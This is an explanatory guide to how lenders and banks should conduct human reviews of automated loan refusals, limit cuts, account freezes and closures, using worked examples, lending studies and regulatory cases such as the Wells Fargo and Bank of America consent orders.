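A customer may request a review without calling it one. Jonas might reply, "My limit is €4,000, please check again, and how do you work this out anyway?" Under EU law, he has asked for a correction of his data, a review and an explanation. Neither the GDPR nor the Consumer Credit Directive requires him to cite an article. Staff who answer calls and messages therefore need to recognise all three requests and pass them on, so that Jonas does not have to start again with a different form.

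The lender should accept evidence with the request and through the same channel. A tick-box form is too narrow, because the most important fact may be one the lender did not anticipate. The lender also should not insist on documents before it accepts the request. Jonas can send a card statement, but Marta has no tenancy agreement to prove that she pays no rent. She can explain that she lives with her parents and perhaps add a letter from them, which the reviewer can assess.

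As soon as the request arrives, the lender should save the application, the credit report, the notice, and the version of the rules, model and cut-off that produced the refusal. If the reviewer opens the file three weeks later and finds a new credit report and a new cut-off, they may be unable to tell what went wrong.

The acknowledgement should state when the lender received the request, what it understands the customer to want, which documents it has, and the date by which it will answer. Jonas can then correct a misunderstanding early, for example if the lender has logged his message only as a complaint. The lender should count the time limit in the relevant law from the day the message arrives, even if it reaches the wrong department, and should not assume that asking for another document pauses it.

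### How many customers ask

There appears to be no published figure for the share of refused customers who ask for a human review. The New York report does not include the number of appeals, and the Berlin and Hamburg reports do not include the number of applicants who requested human intervention. Enrolment in Path to Apple Card cannot be used to estimate this share, because applicants could join only by invitation and the department did not publish the number of invitations.

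A lender can calculate its take-up rate by dividing the number of review requests by the number of adverse decisions. A low rate may mean that most customers accept the decision, or that they do not know they can challenge it. To find out which, the lender could randomly assign refused applicants to receive either its usual notice or a clearer one. If the clearer notice doubled the take-up rate, some people had probably not asked for a review because the usual notice was unclear.

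## Carrying out the review

Ines works part-time at a school in Germany and earns extra money as a freelance illustrator. In December 2026 she applies for a loan of €8,000 to buy a used car. The lender's software rejects her application, and she asks for a review. Her clients pay into a second account in her name, and each month she moves about €800 from there to her main account. The software that sorts her bank transactions classified these payments as transfers between her own accounts and left them out of her income. It counted only her salary of €1,900, although her monthly income is €2,700.

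The lender earns €400 if Ines repays the loan and loses €4,800 if she defaults. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is 400 × (1 − p) − 4,800 × p, or 400 − 5,200p. The lender sets its cut-off at the break-even point, where p is about 7.7 percent. The model estimated her probability of default at 9.4 percent, which gives an expected loss of about €89. With her freelance income included, the estimate is 5.1 percent, which gives an expected profit of about €135. By refusing the loan, the lender gave up that expected profit, but nobody there will know unless the reviewer finds the missing income.

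### Choosing the reviewer

The reviewer should have had no part in the first decision. When software decided alone, this mainly rules out the people who built the model or set the cut-off, because they would be judging their own work.

An underwriter from the ordinary lending team knows the products and can start at once, but she may have to reverse the decisions of close colleagues. A separate review team avoids that problem and learns to recognise recurring faults, though a small lender may not have enough requests to keep a team busy. An outside reviewer is the most independent, but the lender has to share customers' data with her and agree in advance to carry out her decisions. A lender with a few requests a week could reasonably use an underwriter who reports to a different manager for reviews.

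Personal ties and targets can also affect a reviewer's decisions. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender to small businesses where an AI system recommends a decision and a loan officer makes the final one. The lender assigns applications to officers at random. The officer interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and must write down the reasons for the decision. Officers' changes to the AI's terms were less profitable when the officer came from the borrower's home town or was behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. Random assignment makes ties rarer but does not remove them, so a reviewer who knows the customer should pass the case on.

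The lender should put the reviewer's authority in writing, including the amount up to which she can approve a loan alone. A low limit protects the lender from bad loans, but if most cases exceed it, a manager who has not read the file makes the real decision. One solution is to set separate limits for corrections and exceptions. The reviewer could correct data and rerun an application for any amount, because the corrected loan still has to pass the lender's normal tests. She could approve an exception alone only up to €10,000. Above that, a second reviewer would also have to read the file and agree.

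### Evidence first, score second

The reviewer starts with primary evidence, the documents and statements in which a fact first appears, such as bank statements, payslips, the bureau's entry and the customer's own explanation. If Ines's reviewer opened only the summary page, he would see an income of €1,900 and nothing suspicious. But her bank statements show €800 arriving every month from another account in her name. He asks her about it, and she sends statements from that account and some invoices.

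The reviewer could have asked the customer for every document at the start, which avoids a second request but burdens customers with paperwork that may not matter. Asking only for what could change the result is usually better, and a ten-minute call is often enough to find out what that is. A tax assessment would also confirm the freelance income, but it may be more than a year old.

Software can collect the documents, read the amounts, and show the figures from the application, the credit bureau and the statements side by side. Each figure should link to the page it came from. A written summary is riskier, because if the software that misread the transfers also writes the summary, it will repeat the mistake there. Colorado's rules bar AI from assisting in the review, so lenders there can use it only in earlier stages.

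The reviewer should write down his own view before he sees the score. Ines spends about €1,500 a month on living costs, and the loan would cost her €250, which leaves €950. In her worst month of the past year she had €2,000, which would still have left €250. He notes that she can afford the loan and that he would approve it. The system shows him the 9.4 percent and the main factors behind it only after he has recorded this.

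This order is meant to limit automation bias, but it only partly works because the reviewer already knows that the lender refused the applicant. It also takes longer, and a reviewer who never saw the model's reasons would lose useful information. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone, though by different margins in the four conditions.

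In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu attributed the gain to a few cases in which evaluators corrected specific mistakes. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Showing the rationale barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them disagree in the right cases, especially when the highlighted factors seemed to contradict each other. A reviewer who forms a view before reading the model's reasons may get both benefits, but the experiment does not establish that, because it varied what people saw and not the order in which they saw it.

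### Data, rule and model

Once the reviewer has the score, he should examine the data, the policy rules and the model's fit separately. If he only forms a general impression that Ines is reliable, he may approve the loan without finding out why the software refused it.

| Check | Question | Finding in Ines's case | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Does every figure match its source? | €800 a month of income is missing | Correct it and rerun the application |
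| Policy rule | Did the lender apply the right version, and do the rule's assumptions hold for this customer? | She passed every rule | None |
| Model fit | Did the model learn from enough people like her, and does it lack any important fact? | Few past borrowers had mixed income, and they defaulted about as often as predicted | Accept the corrected 5.1 percent, with some caution |

The data check has to cover mistakes that favor the customer as well as those that count against them. A reviewer who finds a debt that the software missed should include it, but only after asking the customer about it.

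In the rule check, the reviewer asks whether the rule did what the lender intended. At this step he would catch a false assumption like the one about Marta's rent.

Model fit is the hardest check because a single file shows almost nothing about it. The reviewer needs figures from the decision owner on how the model has performed for similar people. Suppose the model predicted 20 defaults among the lender's 400 past borrowers with mixed income, and 24 occurred. That default rate of 6 percent is below the cut-off, but with so few people, chance alone could produce 24 defaults even if the true rate were 8 percent. The figure therefore gives the reviewer some reassurance but does not prove that the true rate is below the cut-off.

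After the correction, the software can recalculate the probability, and the reviewer compares the result with his own view. Both now support approval, so he approves the loan without an override.

### When the data are right

Tomasz asks the same lender for the same loan, and the model also gives him 9.4 percent. He missed two card payments after he lost his job in the spring. In September he started a permanent job at a slightly higher salary. Every figure in the file is correct and the lender applied the right rules, so he can argue only from his circumstances.

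The reviewer has to judge whether Tomasz is a better risk than other applicants with the same 9.4 percent probability of default, and can use odds to work out how much better he needs to be. At that probability, about 9.6 people repay for each one who defaults. At the break-even point, exactly 12 do. Evidence in his favour is therefore strong enough if it is at least 1.25 times as common among people who repay as among people who default, because 9.6 × 1.25 is 12.

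Suppose half of the similar applicants who repay could show a new permanent contract. The contract would then justify the loan if no more than 40 percent of those who default could show one. This seems a modest requirement, but the reviewer must not count the same fact twice. If the model already uses Tomasz's current salary, the 9.4 percent already reflects some of the good news about his job. The model's inputs probably do not include why he missed the payments, or that the cause has gone.

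No reviewer knows these proportions exactly, and the lender will learn them slowly. Among 100 exceptions, a true default rate of 7.7 percent would produce about eight defaults, and a rate of 9.4 percent would produce about nine. Even several years of records might not show whether the exceptions were profitable.

The reviewer could also change the offer. If a guarantor cut the lender's loss on default to €3,000, the expected profit would be 400 − 3,400p, the break-even point would rise to about 11.8 percent, and the loan would earn about €80 on average at 9.4 percent. In the EU this would not be enough, because the lender must find that Tomasz is likely to repay, and a guarantor mainly protects the lender. A smaller loan addresses that requirement better, because lower instalments may make default less likely. The break-even point does not change if the profit and the loss shrink in proportion.

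The reviewer may also decide that the new job is too recent and uphold the refusal. The review is still genuine if they considered the explanation and could have approved the loan.

### What lending experiments found

The evidence on whether people improve on a model's lending decisions is mixed, mainly because the studies gave people different tasks. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 firms that sell goods on credit to other firms and buy risk scores and recommended credit lines from a scoring company. About half of these lenders, chosen at random, received a slider that let them move a recommended credit line up or down to reflect their own expertise and private information. The slider became available at the end of November 2018, and the study followed the loans until February 2019.

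Lenders with the slider departed from the model more often or by larger amounts, and this increase was 18 percent larger than in the control group. They did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts to some customers' credit and fewer, larger increases to others'. Late payments fell 13 percent more than in the control group. The gain came from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence, where the lender could have information the model lacked. Results were worse than in the control group for customers whom several lenders were competing to supply, though lenders may have accepted that risk to win sales.

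This study counted payments up to 30 days late as defaults, a much milder outcome than the €4,800 loss in Ines's case. Its results cover only two months of repayments by businesses and a model from 2017. People added nothing where the model had a firm's social media data, so their advantage may have shrunk as models gained access to more data.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared software with human underwriters at a large US car lender that had introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about two million applications to one or the other, and about 140,000 became loans. The software's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable and 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, while the human underwriters charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points lower.

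The gap was widest for loans just below 125 percent of the car's value. Above that line, underwriters needed an exception and had to charge more. They were competing with other lenders for the dealers' loans, so lending to risky borrowers just below the line was an easy way to win business. Three years later, the default rate there was 8 percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the human underwriters' loans. People's judgment is therefore weakest close to a threshold when they gain from approving, and many requests for review will come from applicants close to a threshold. A reviewer without sales targets should be under less pressure to approve.

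The abstract of the version published in 2025, *Rise of the Machines*, also reports that people matched the software on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky and complex ones. This finding is more worrying for reviews, because refused applicants are mostly in the second group. But these underwriters worked in place of the software, and no customer was pointing out a particular mistake to them. Tomasz's reviewer has the model's estimate and an explanation that the model lacks, which is closer to the slider experiment.

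The Chinese study is the closest to a review, because officers saw the AI's recommendation and then spoke to the applicant. The AI had recommended refusing about 61 percent of the loans they approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent on whether the officers' decisions improved returns. In their introduction they report a positive average contribution by the officers, but their detailed results show an average loss of about 0.5 percent of the amount lent and a typical effect close to zero. Both figures rest on an estimate of what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms, and neither includes applications the officers refused.

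The officers' changes earned more when their notes recorded facts such as relatives willing to help repay or an explanation of an old lawsuit. They earned less when the borrower already had loans elsewhere. Those cases involve combining many figures, which software does well. Reviewers should therefore focus on facts the model lacks and be slow to reweigh those it already has.

A review can also leave a customer worse off. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) examines loans made from 2007 to 2020 on LendingClub, a US lending platform that selected some borrowers at random for verification. Verified borrowers paid higher interest than others with identical credit profiles. The increases helped predict defaults even after accounting for the algorithm's own estimate, so some were probably justified, but they may also reflect staff's fear of being blamed for bad loans. The study's conclusion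 depends on its assumption that a person reviewed the algorithm's rate during verification. Lenders should not raise the price of a loan because the customer asked for a review, unless the review uncovers false information, because this would discourage people from asking.

Newer software may change how reviewers work more than it changes the need for them. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered trial that gives randomly chosen loan officers an AI assistant trained on the bank's past lending. The trial was due to run until the end of September 2026 and will compare approval rates and the performance of approved loans. It concerns ordinary lending, so it will not show whether an assistant helps someone who has to question an earlier decision.

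### Exceptions and discrimination

An exception for Tomasz would be unfair if another applicant with the same history and new job did not get one. Reviewers may find some people's explanations more believable, or be more willing to help applicants who remind them of themselves. Khoei's paper on automated underwriting cites 2024 research by Howell and colleagues, which found that automation reduced discriminatory credit decisions. This is a serious argument for keeping exceptions rare.

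However, the model can also be wrong about whole groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender whose model did not use race or gender. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, and loans to men and Black borrowers earned lower profits. If a model overstated women's risk by a fifth, a woman with a true default probability of 7 percent would be scored at 8.4 percent. Ines's lender, which has a cut-off of 7.7 percent, would refuse her unless it departed from the model.

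A reviewer could not see that fault in her file, because it appears only when someone compares predictions with repayments across thousands of borrowers. Individual exceptions are therefore a poor remedy for a biased model. Coots and colleagues showed that including race and gender in the model would correct the bias, but lenders leave them out to comply with fair lending law, so the decision owner has no simple remedy.

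Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether human discretion improves or worsens decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, reviews earlier studies of people who use scores. In one, people overrode incorrect scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. In pretrial detention, judges' discretion widened racial disparities. In lending, *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports a field experiment with an Asian microloan company in which evaluators showed less gender bias when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. That result supports giving reviewers the full file and the model's reasons rather than a short summary.

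Even impartial reviewers can produce unequal results if some groups ask for reviews more often. Suppose a lender refuses 35,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 4 percent ask for a review, but in the second only 2 percent do, perhaps because fewer of them read the notice in their first language. Reviewers then handle 1,400 cases from the first group and 700 from the second. If they change 20 percent of decisions in both groups, 280 people in the first group get a loan and 140 in the second.

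A lender should allow exceptions on written grounds that apply to everyone. Never making exceptions would be consistent, but it would make the review pointless for someone like Tomasz. The lender could list accepted grounds, such as a new permanent job or a past illness that caused missed payments, and state what evidence each requires. A closed list is easy to apply evenly but leaves out circumstances its writers did not foresee, so the lender could also allow other exceptions when a second reviewer agrees. It should then compare exceptions across groups, as far as it holds the data, and correct any error for everyone affected, including those who never asked for a review.

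### Reasons, records and feedback

The reviewer's answer should address the customer's arguments. Ines needs to know that the lender missed her freelance income, has corrected the mistake and will now lend to her. If the reviewer refuses Tomasz, he should say that he accepts Tomasz's explanation for the missed payments, and explain why three months in a new job were not enough. He should also say what would change the result, such as six months of salary payments, and where Tomasz can complain. Software can draft the letter, but the reviewer should write the reasons himself, because a fluent draft can contain a reason that he never considered.

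The record should contain enough for another person to reconstruct the review. Besides the files that the lender saved when the request arrived, it should include the reviewer's name and authority, any new documents, the result of each check, the decision and the reasons. It should also show when the reviewer wrote down a first view and when the reviewer opened the score. Software can record these times automatically, and they are better evidence of an independent review than a ticked box. The lender should keep the wrong figure as well as the corrected one, since overwriting €1,900 with €2,700 would erase the evidence of the mistake.

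Finally, the reviewer reports the fault to the decision owner. Other customers probably also move freelance income between their own accounts, and the lender can use software to search past refusals for regular payments from another account in the applicant's name. Suppose the search finds 1,400 such refusals in a year, of which 420 would pass with the income included. If 3 percent of those 420 applicants ask for a review, about 13 will have the mistake corrected, and the other 407 will not unless the lender reopens their cases itself. At the €135 the lender expects to earn on Ines's loan, all 420 loans would be worth about €57,000, which may well cover the cost of reopening the cases.

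A reviewer should report a suspected fault even when the customer's result does not change. If adding the missing income had lowered Ines's probability only from 9.4 to 8 percent, the lender would still have refused her, but the same error could have led it to wrongly refuse the next applicant.

### How many reviewers

Suppose the lender refuses 70,000 applications a year, 3 percent of the refused applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes. That is 2,100 reviews and 1,575 hours, or roughly a year's work for one full-time employee after holidays and training. But one person is not enough, because someone else has to cover absences and give the second opinion on exceptions, so two or three trained people who also do other work would be safer.

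The 45-minute average combines two kinds of case. If 60 percent are data corrections that take 25 minutes and 40 percent are judgements like Tomasz's that take 75, the corrections need 525 hours a year and the judgements 1,050. A 45-minute target for every review would allow too much time for corrections and too little for judgements. If software that collects documents saved ten minutes per review, the lender could use the 350 hours saved each year for the harder cases.

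Requests do not arrive evenly. In an ordinary month, the lender handles 175 reviews, which take about 131 hours. If a newspaper story or a faulty update tripled the number of requests, the lender would need nearly 400 hours that month to meet the same legal deadline. It should therefore train some underwriters as reserves and check in advance that they had no part in the refusals they would review.

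At an assumed cost of €40 an hour, 1,575 hours come to €63,000. If each corrected refusal gains the lender €135, about 467 of the 2,100 reviews, or 22 percent, would have to succeed to cover that cost. The lender owes the reviews even if they do not pay for themselves, but a manager may be tempted to save money by shortening them. In the Chinese study, officers' decisions were slightly less profitable in the busiest hours and in the last half hour before dinner, although this effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues included all their other factors. A reviewer who spends 45 minutes on each case could finish nine in a seven-hour day without a break, but six or seven is more realistic because the reviewer also has to telephone customers and wait for their documents.

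## Reviewing limit cuts, frozen accounts and closures

When Ines asked for a review of her refused loan, she still had her salary and could have tried another lender. A customer whose bank freezes her account is in a worse position because she cannot reach her own money. She did not apply for anything, and she may find out about the freeze when a shop declines her card. The law may also forbid the bank to tell her why. A month-long review may be tolerable for a car loan, but it is nearly useless to someone who needs the money for rent due on Monday.

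A lender loses little while it reconsiders a refusal, because it has not paid out any money, but if a bank lifts a freeze too soon, a thief can empty the account in minutes. The reviewer therefore has to decide early what the customer may do with the account during the review.

### Four restrictions

A limit cut reduces what a customer may borrow. A transaction hold stops a single payment or deposit, an account freeze stops all or most use of the account, and a closure ends the contract.

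| Restriction | Usual trigger | Who decides | Is a right to review likely? | Does it stay in force during a review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit cut | A behavioural score, or a cut to a whole segment of customers | Managers set the rule and software applies it | In the EU and UK, if software acted alone and the effect is significant | Usually, though the lender is free to restore the limit |
| Transaction hold | A fraud alert about one payment or deposit | Software, then a fraud investigator | Rarely, because most holds are short | Yes, until the customer confirms the payment or the investigator clears it |
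| Account freeze | A fraud or money-laundering alert, missing documents, or a legal order | Software or an investigator, or the authority that made the order | In the EU and UK, if software acted alone | Usually, but the bank can often narrow it |
| Closure | Suspected crime, missing documents, inactivity or a commercial choice | Usually an employee, often after an alert | In the EU and UK, if software acted alone, with more EU protection from July 2027 | The account normally stays open during the notice period, if there is one |

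Colorado's Act excludes fraud and money-laundering controls, so it will help with some limit cuts but few freezes.

The length of a restriction matters when a customer relies on data protection law. Baker McKenzie (2025) includes prolonged or permanent impact, along with exclusion or discrimination, in its test for whether a decision has an effect similar to a legal one. A hold on Jonas's whole month's wages over a long weekend might qualify, but a ten-minute hold while he confirms a payment by text message would not.

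Neither the EU nor the UK provisions on human intervention suspend a restriction on an account during the review. Article 18 of the GDPR comes closest to interim relief, because a customer who disputes the accuracy of her data can require a firm to restrict its use of the data while it checks them. She could argue that the lender may not keep a limit cut in force based on a disputed figure. But the article has exceptions, including one for protecting another person's rights, and a bank that suspects fraud would probably rely on them.

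### Limit cuts

Marta's neighbour owes €1,800 on a credit card with a limit of €5,000. Her lender cuts the limit to €2,000 after she takes out a loan elsewhere. She was using 36 percent of her limit and now uses 90 percent, although she has spent nothing more on the card. On the scorecard that refused Jonas, this change alone would take 65 points off her score. A cut can therefore make a customer look riskier to every lender that buys her credit report, and could lead to further cuts.

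Her right to a review is weaker than Marta's. The Consumer Credit Directive lets a customer ask for a review of the decision to grant credit, and a cut to an existing limit does not fit that description well. She would probably have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and show that software alone made a decision with a significant effect on her. The lender might reply that its managers chose which segment to cut, but that argument is as weak here as it was for the payment ceiling that Marta failed.

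The reviewer should check whether the fact that triggered the cut is accurate and whether the customer belongs in the segment. If both are correct, only a reviewer with authority to exempt individuals can help the customer. Without that authority, the review can correct only clerical errors.

Restoring the old limit during the review would usually cost the lender little. Suppose the customer has a 5 percent chance of defaulting within a year and, before defaulting, would spend the extra €3,000 and repay none of it. Over a 45-day review, the expected loss is 3,000 × 0.05 × 45/365, or about €18. The true figure may be higher, because customers who are about to default have the most reason to ask for the old limit back. A cautious lender could set a temporary limit that covers her balance and a month's normal spending. The lender should also wait until the review is over to report the lower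 limit to the credit bureau, or correct the record if she wins.

### What the EU will require from July 2027

From 10 July 2027, restrictions that banks in the EU impose to prevent money laundering will come under the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), which entered into force on 9 July 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1624*. Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows banks and other firms under the regulation to make decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, subject to three conditions.

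The system may use only data that the firm obtained through its customer checks under the regulation. Some decisions must also have "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". These are decisions to start, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to raise or lower the level of checks on a customer. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to the firm's reports of suspicion to the authorities.

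A bank that closes an account after an automated alert will therefore have to involve a person whether or not the customer asks, whereas under Article 22(3) of the GDPR it can wait until the customer requests human intervention. The regulation does not define "meaningful", but routine approval is unlikely to be enough, as under the GDPR.

The list of decisions that require human involvement does not mention freezing an existing customer's account. It also does not cover blocking a payment from that account, because "occasional transaction" means one outside an established relationship. The customer could probably still demand an explanation and challenge the freeze, because the condition granting those rights covers automated decisions generally. To get a person involved, she would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, or argue that a freeze lasting several months amounts to ending the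 relationship.

Article 76(4) prohibits firms from processing data for commercial purposes on the basis of the regulation. A lender that cut a customer's card limit because of a money-laundering alert would probably break that rule. If the data concern crime, the firm must also be able to distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A reviewer who finds "fraud" in a file therefore has to establish whether the word refers to a conviction or to an allegation, such as one in a newspaper.

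### The ban on alerting a suspect

The exception for suspicion reports exists because a warned suspect can move money or destroy evidence. The European Union's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) bars a firm and its staff from telling the customer or third persons that it is assessing or has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, that it has sent or will send information to the authorities, or that a money-laundering analysis is or may be under way. National laws already contain similar bans. The regulation lets members of professions such as law and accountancy try to dissuade a client from breaking the law. Banks have no such exemption, so a bank's reviewer cannot hint that a customer should stop taking cash from a relative.

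The ban limits what the reviewer may tell the customer, but the reviewer can still examine the whole case. He can ask for the invoice behind a payment, as the bank might in any routine check, without mentioning a report. If the customer's explanation convinces him and no legal order prevents it, he can lift the freeze without having to tell the customer what the suspicion was.

The reviewer needs to know whether a suspicious activity report exists, or he might reveal it by accident or promise to release funds that an authority has blocked. Call centre staff are better off not knowing. They should see a neutral status and avoid telling any customer that there is no report, because a customer who isn't told this could infer that there is one about her.

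Withholding reasons can also reveal that a bank has reported a customer. Suppose a bank restricts 1,000 accounts and gives full reasons to everyone except the 50 customers it has reported. Anyone who receives a letter without full reasons can then tell that they have been reported. If the bank has a separate lawful ground for withholding details from another 200 customers, for example to protect its fraud controls, only one in five of those letters goes to someone it has reported. But the bank should not withhold reasons from customers merely to hide which others it has reported.

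As with trade secrets, the bank needs a full internal record of the reasons and a separate letter that omits whatever the ban covers. It may disclose the record to supervisors and to the authorities that investigate money laundering. It is unclear whether an ombudsman is one of these bodies, so the bank needs legal advice before sending one the complete file.

### Closing a payment account in the UK

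Since 28 April 2026, British customers have had stronger rights when a bank closes their account. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require a provider to give at least 90 days' notice and explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. The provider must also explain how to complain and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The regulations apply whether software or an employee made the decision, and they do not require a human review.

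The new notice rules cover only open-ended contracts made on or after that date. If Marta's neighbour had opened her British account ten years ago, the bank could close it with two months' notice. It would not have to give reasons under these rules unless it was a basic account. Larger businesses can agree to give up the protection.

A provider need not give any notice if it cannot complete the required customer checks, if immigration law requires the closure, or if the regulator or a minister orders it. The same applies if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a link between its service and a serious crime, or reasonably believes that the customer used the account in connection with an offence while supplying goods or services. If a customer harasses staff or obtained the account with false information, the provider must give notice and reasons without delay, but the 90-day notice period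 does not apply. Other legal duties override the notice rules where the two conflict, so a bank does not have to disclose a report of its suspicions.

The exception for serious crime could cover many contested closures. An earlier draft required "reasonable belief", but firms objected that this was too hard to meet, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). Whether an alert from fraud software is enough to give a bank reasonable grounds for suspicion depends on how often such alerts are right. If nine in ten are false alarms, the bank would have a much stronger basis for suspicion after a person had checked the case.

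A complaint is more useful with 90 days' notice of closure than with two months'. According to MoneyHelper's public guide *How to sort a problem with your bank account*, banks have eight weeks to investigate a complaint and reply before the customer turns to the ombudsman. A customer who complains on the first day of notice and gets a reply on the last permitted day would have 34 days left with 90 days' notice, but only about five with two months'. Neither is likely to be enough for an ombudsman's decision, so a bank that takes the complaint seriously should postpone the closure unless the law prevents it.

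### Wells Fargo's freezes

Wells Fargo froze far more of its customers' money than it needed to, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). From at least 2011 to October 2016, an automated system flagged accounts that seemed to have received a fraudulent deposit and passed them to employees. The bank typically froze all of the customer's accounts, even though it suspected only one deposit. Customers could not use any of their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it.

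The freezes affected more than one million customers, and the bank agreed to pay them over $160 million, or roughly $160 each. The order's total penalty of $1.7 billion and redress of more than $2 billion also covered car loans, mortgages and fees. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings. The bank announced in January 2025 that the order had ended (Wells Fargo (2025)).

The CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" in its press release, but the order describes employee review after the filter. Those employees apparently weren't in the habit of choosing a smaller measure, or perhaps lacked the authority to. In a working review, they would have identified which money was in doubt and held only that deposit. The order required the bank to do this whenever it was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud, but allowed it to block all withdrawals in more serious cases.

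### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states onto prepaid cards, and in the summer of 2020 many cardholders reported transactions they had not made. Until September, the bank's staff might compare the place of a withdrawal with the customer's address, look at cash machine footage or call the customer. The bank then replaced these checks with an automated filter with three indicators, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). If a report matched any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred. For most of the next six months, it also froze the card account. A customer could therefore lose access to the rest of her benefits because she had reported a theft.

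Until June 2021, Bank of America relied on the filter alone for about 188,000 reports from more than 100,000 people. It also applied the filter to over 11,000 older claims in California that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Customers went weeks or months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The CFPB imposed a $100 million penalty and ordered compensation. An OCC penalty brought the total fines to $225 million, as the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* reports. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

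Customers had almost no way to get a person to review their case. In California, the bank's denial letters did not mention the freeze, and customers had to prove their identity again to the state employment agency, which answered and resolved 1 percent of its calls in August 2020. Bank staff could unfreeze accounts, but the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through politicians, lawyers, legal aid groups or the media.

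In an internal presentation, the bank called "a detailed review of specific accounts" unmanageable at that volume. A rough estimate makes this doubtful. At half an hour each, 188,000 reports would have taken 94,000 hours to review, the work of about 75 full-time employees over about 36 weeks. At an assumed $40 an hour, that comes to under $4 million. The real caseload was probably larger, since the figure counts only reports from people the bank wrongly turned down, and hiring during the pandemic was hard. Even three times the work would have cost about $11 million.

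Most of the benefit would have come from simple steps the bank had used before. A reviewer who saw a withdrawal 2,000 miles from the cardholder's home, or spoke to her for five minutes, could often have recognised a genuine theft. The bank eased the problem in March 2021, when it began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts and let customers verify their identity with it. The order later prohibited the bank from freezing a benefit account, or rejecting a report of an unauthorised transaction, solely because of an automated filter.

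Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, already provided a form of interim relief. A bank has ten business days to investigate a reported error, and can take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, only if it provisionally credits the disputed amount. The bureau found that Bank of America had missed these deadlines too. The rule is a good model for reviews because the bank, rather than the customer, goes without the money during a longer investigation.

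A more recent complaint suggests that slow reviews can do similar harm on a smaller scale. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman's decision 26-00094 (CIFO's *Ombudsman Decision*) concerns an HSBC customer in Jersey whose account the bank restricted on 9 December 2025 while it sought information from her. On 13 March, 94 days later, the bank wrote to tell her that it would close the account. This is one complaint, and the restriction accompanied a request for information, so the case is not equivalent to the American filters. But it does show why a review needs a time limit even when an employee is handling it.

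### A procedure for reviewing a freeze

Daniel has €2,900 in his account, mostly wages, when a stranger pays him €6,000 for his motorbike. An hour later he tries to send €5,000 to a dealer for a newer one. The €6,000 came from a recently opened account, so fraud software freezes his whole account on Friday evening. His rent of €850 is due on Monday, so he calls the bank.

The general review steps still apply, but they come too late for Daniel unless someone deals with his rent first. The bank could follow the timetable below. No law sets these limits, though a shorter legal limit may apply in a particular case.

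| Stage | Time limit | Task | If the bank misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 4 hours from the request, weekends included | Ask what the customer must pay in the next week and what other money he can use | Treat the case as urgent |
| Partial release | 24 hours from the request if urgent, otherwise 3 days | Confirm his identity and release money that is not in doubt | A duty manager decides the same day |
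| Full review | 10 working days from the request | Examine the evidence and his explanation, then lift, narrow or keep the freeze | The case goes to a senior fraud or money-laundering officer |
| Escalation | 5 more working days | An officer who did not impose the freeze decides and records the reasons | The freeze ends unless the law requires it |

Banks should prioritise cases by hardship, not by how loudly the customer complains. Cases that affect rent, medicine, employees' wages or benefits that are someone's only income should come first. If the bank can see last month's rent payment in Daniel's account, it needs no further proof from him. Staff who answer the phone need a way to reach the reviewer directly, including at weekends.

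How much the bank can release depends on the reason for the freeze. If only the €6,000 looks doubtful, the reviewer can hold that amount and release the €2,900 already in the account, which covers the rent. If the bank suspects that a thief has taken over the account, any release could harm Daniel, so it has to verify his identity first, by calling a known number or at a branch. If it suspects money laundering, the reviewer needs approval from the officer responsible for suspicion reports, and may have to tell Daniel only that the bank has released part of his money. If an authority ordered the freeze, the reviewer can check that the bank has applied the order to the right person and sum, but cannot lift the freeze.

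In the full review, Daniel sends the advertisement, his messages with the buyer and the dealer's invoice. The reviewer compares them with the payment and asks the buyer's bank whether its customer has reported a fraud. If the documents match the payment and the bank has no fraud report, the reviewer releases the €6,000. He cannot be certain that the payment is legitimate, because a theft may go unnoticed for weeks. He could release the €5,000 for the dealer first, since the invoice identifies the recipient, and hold the other €1,000 a little longer.

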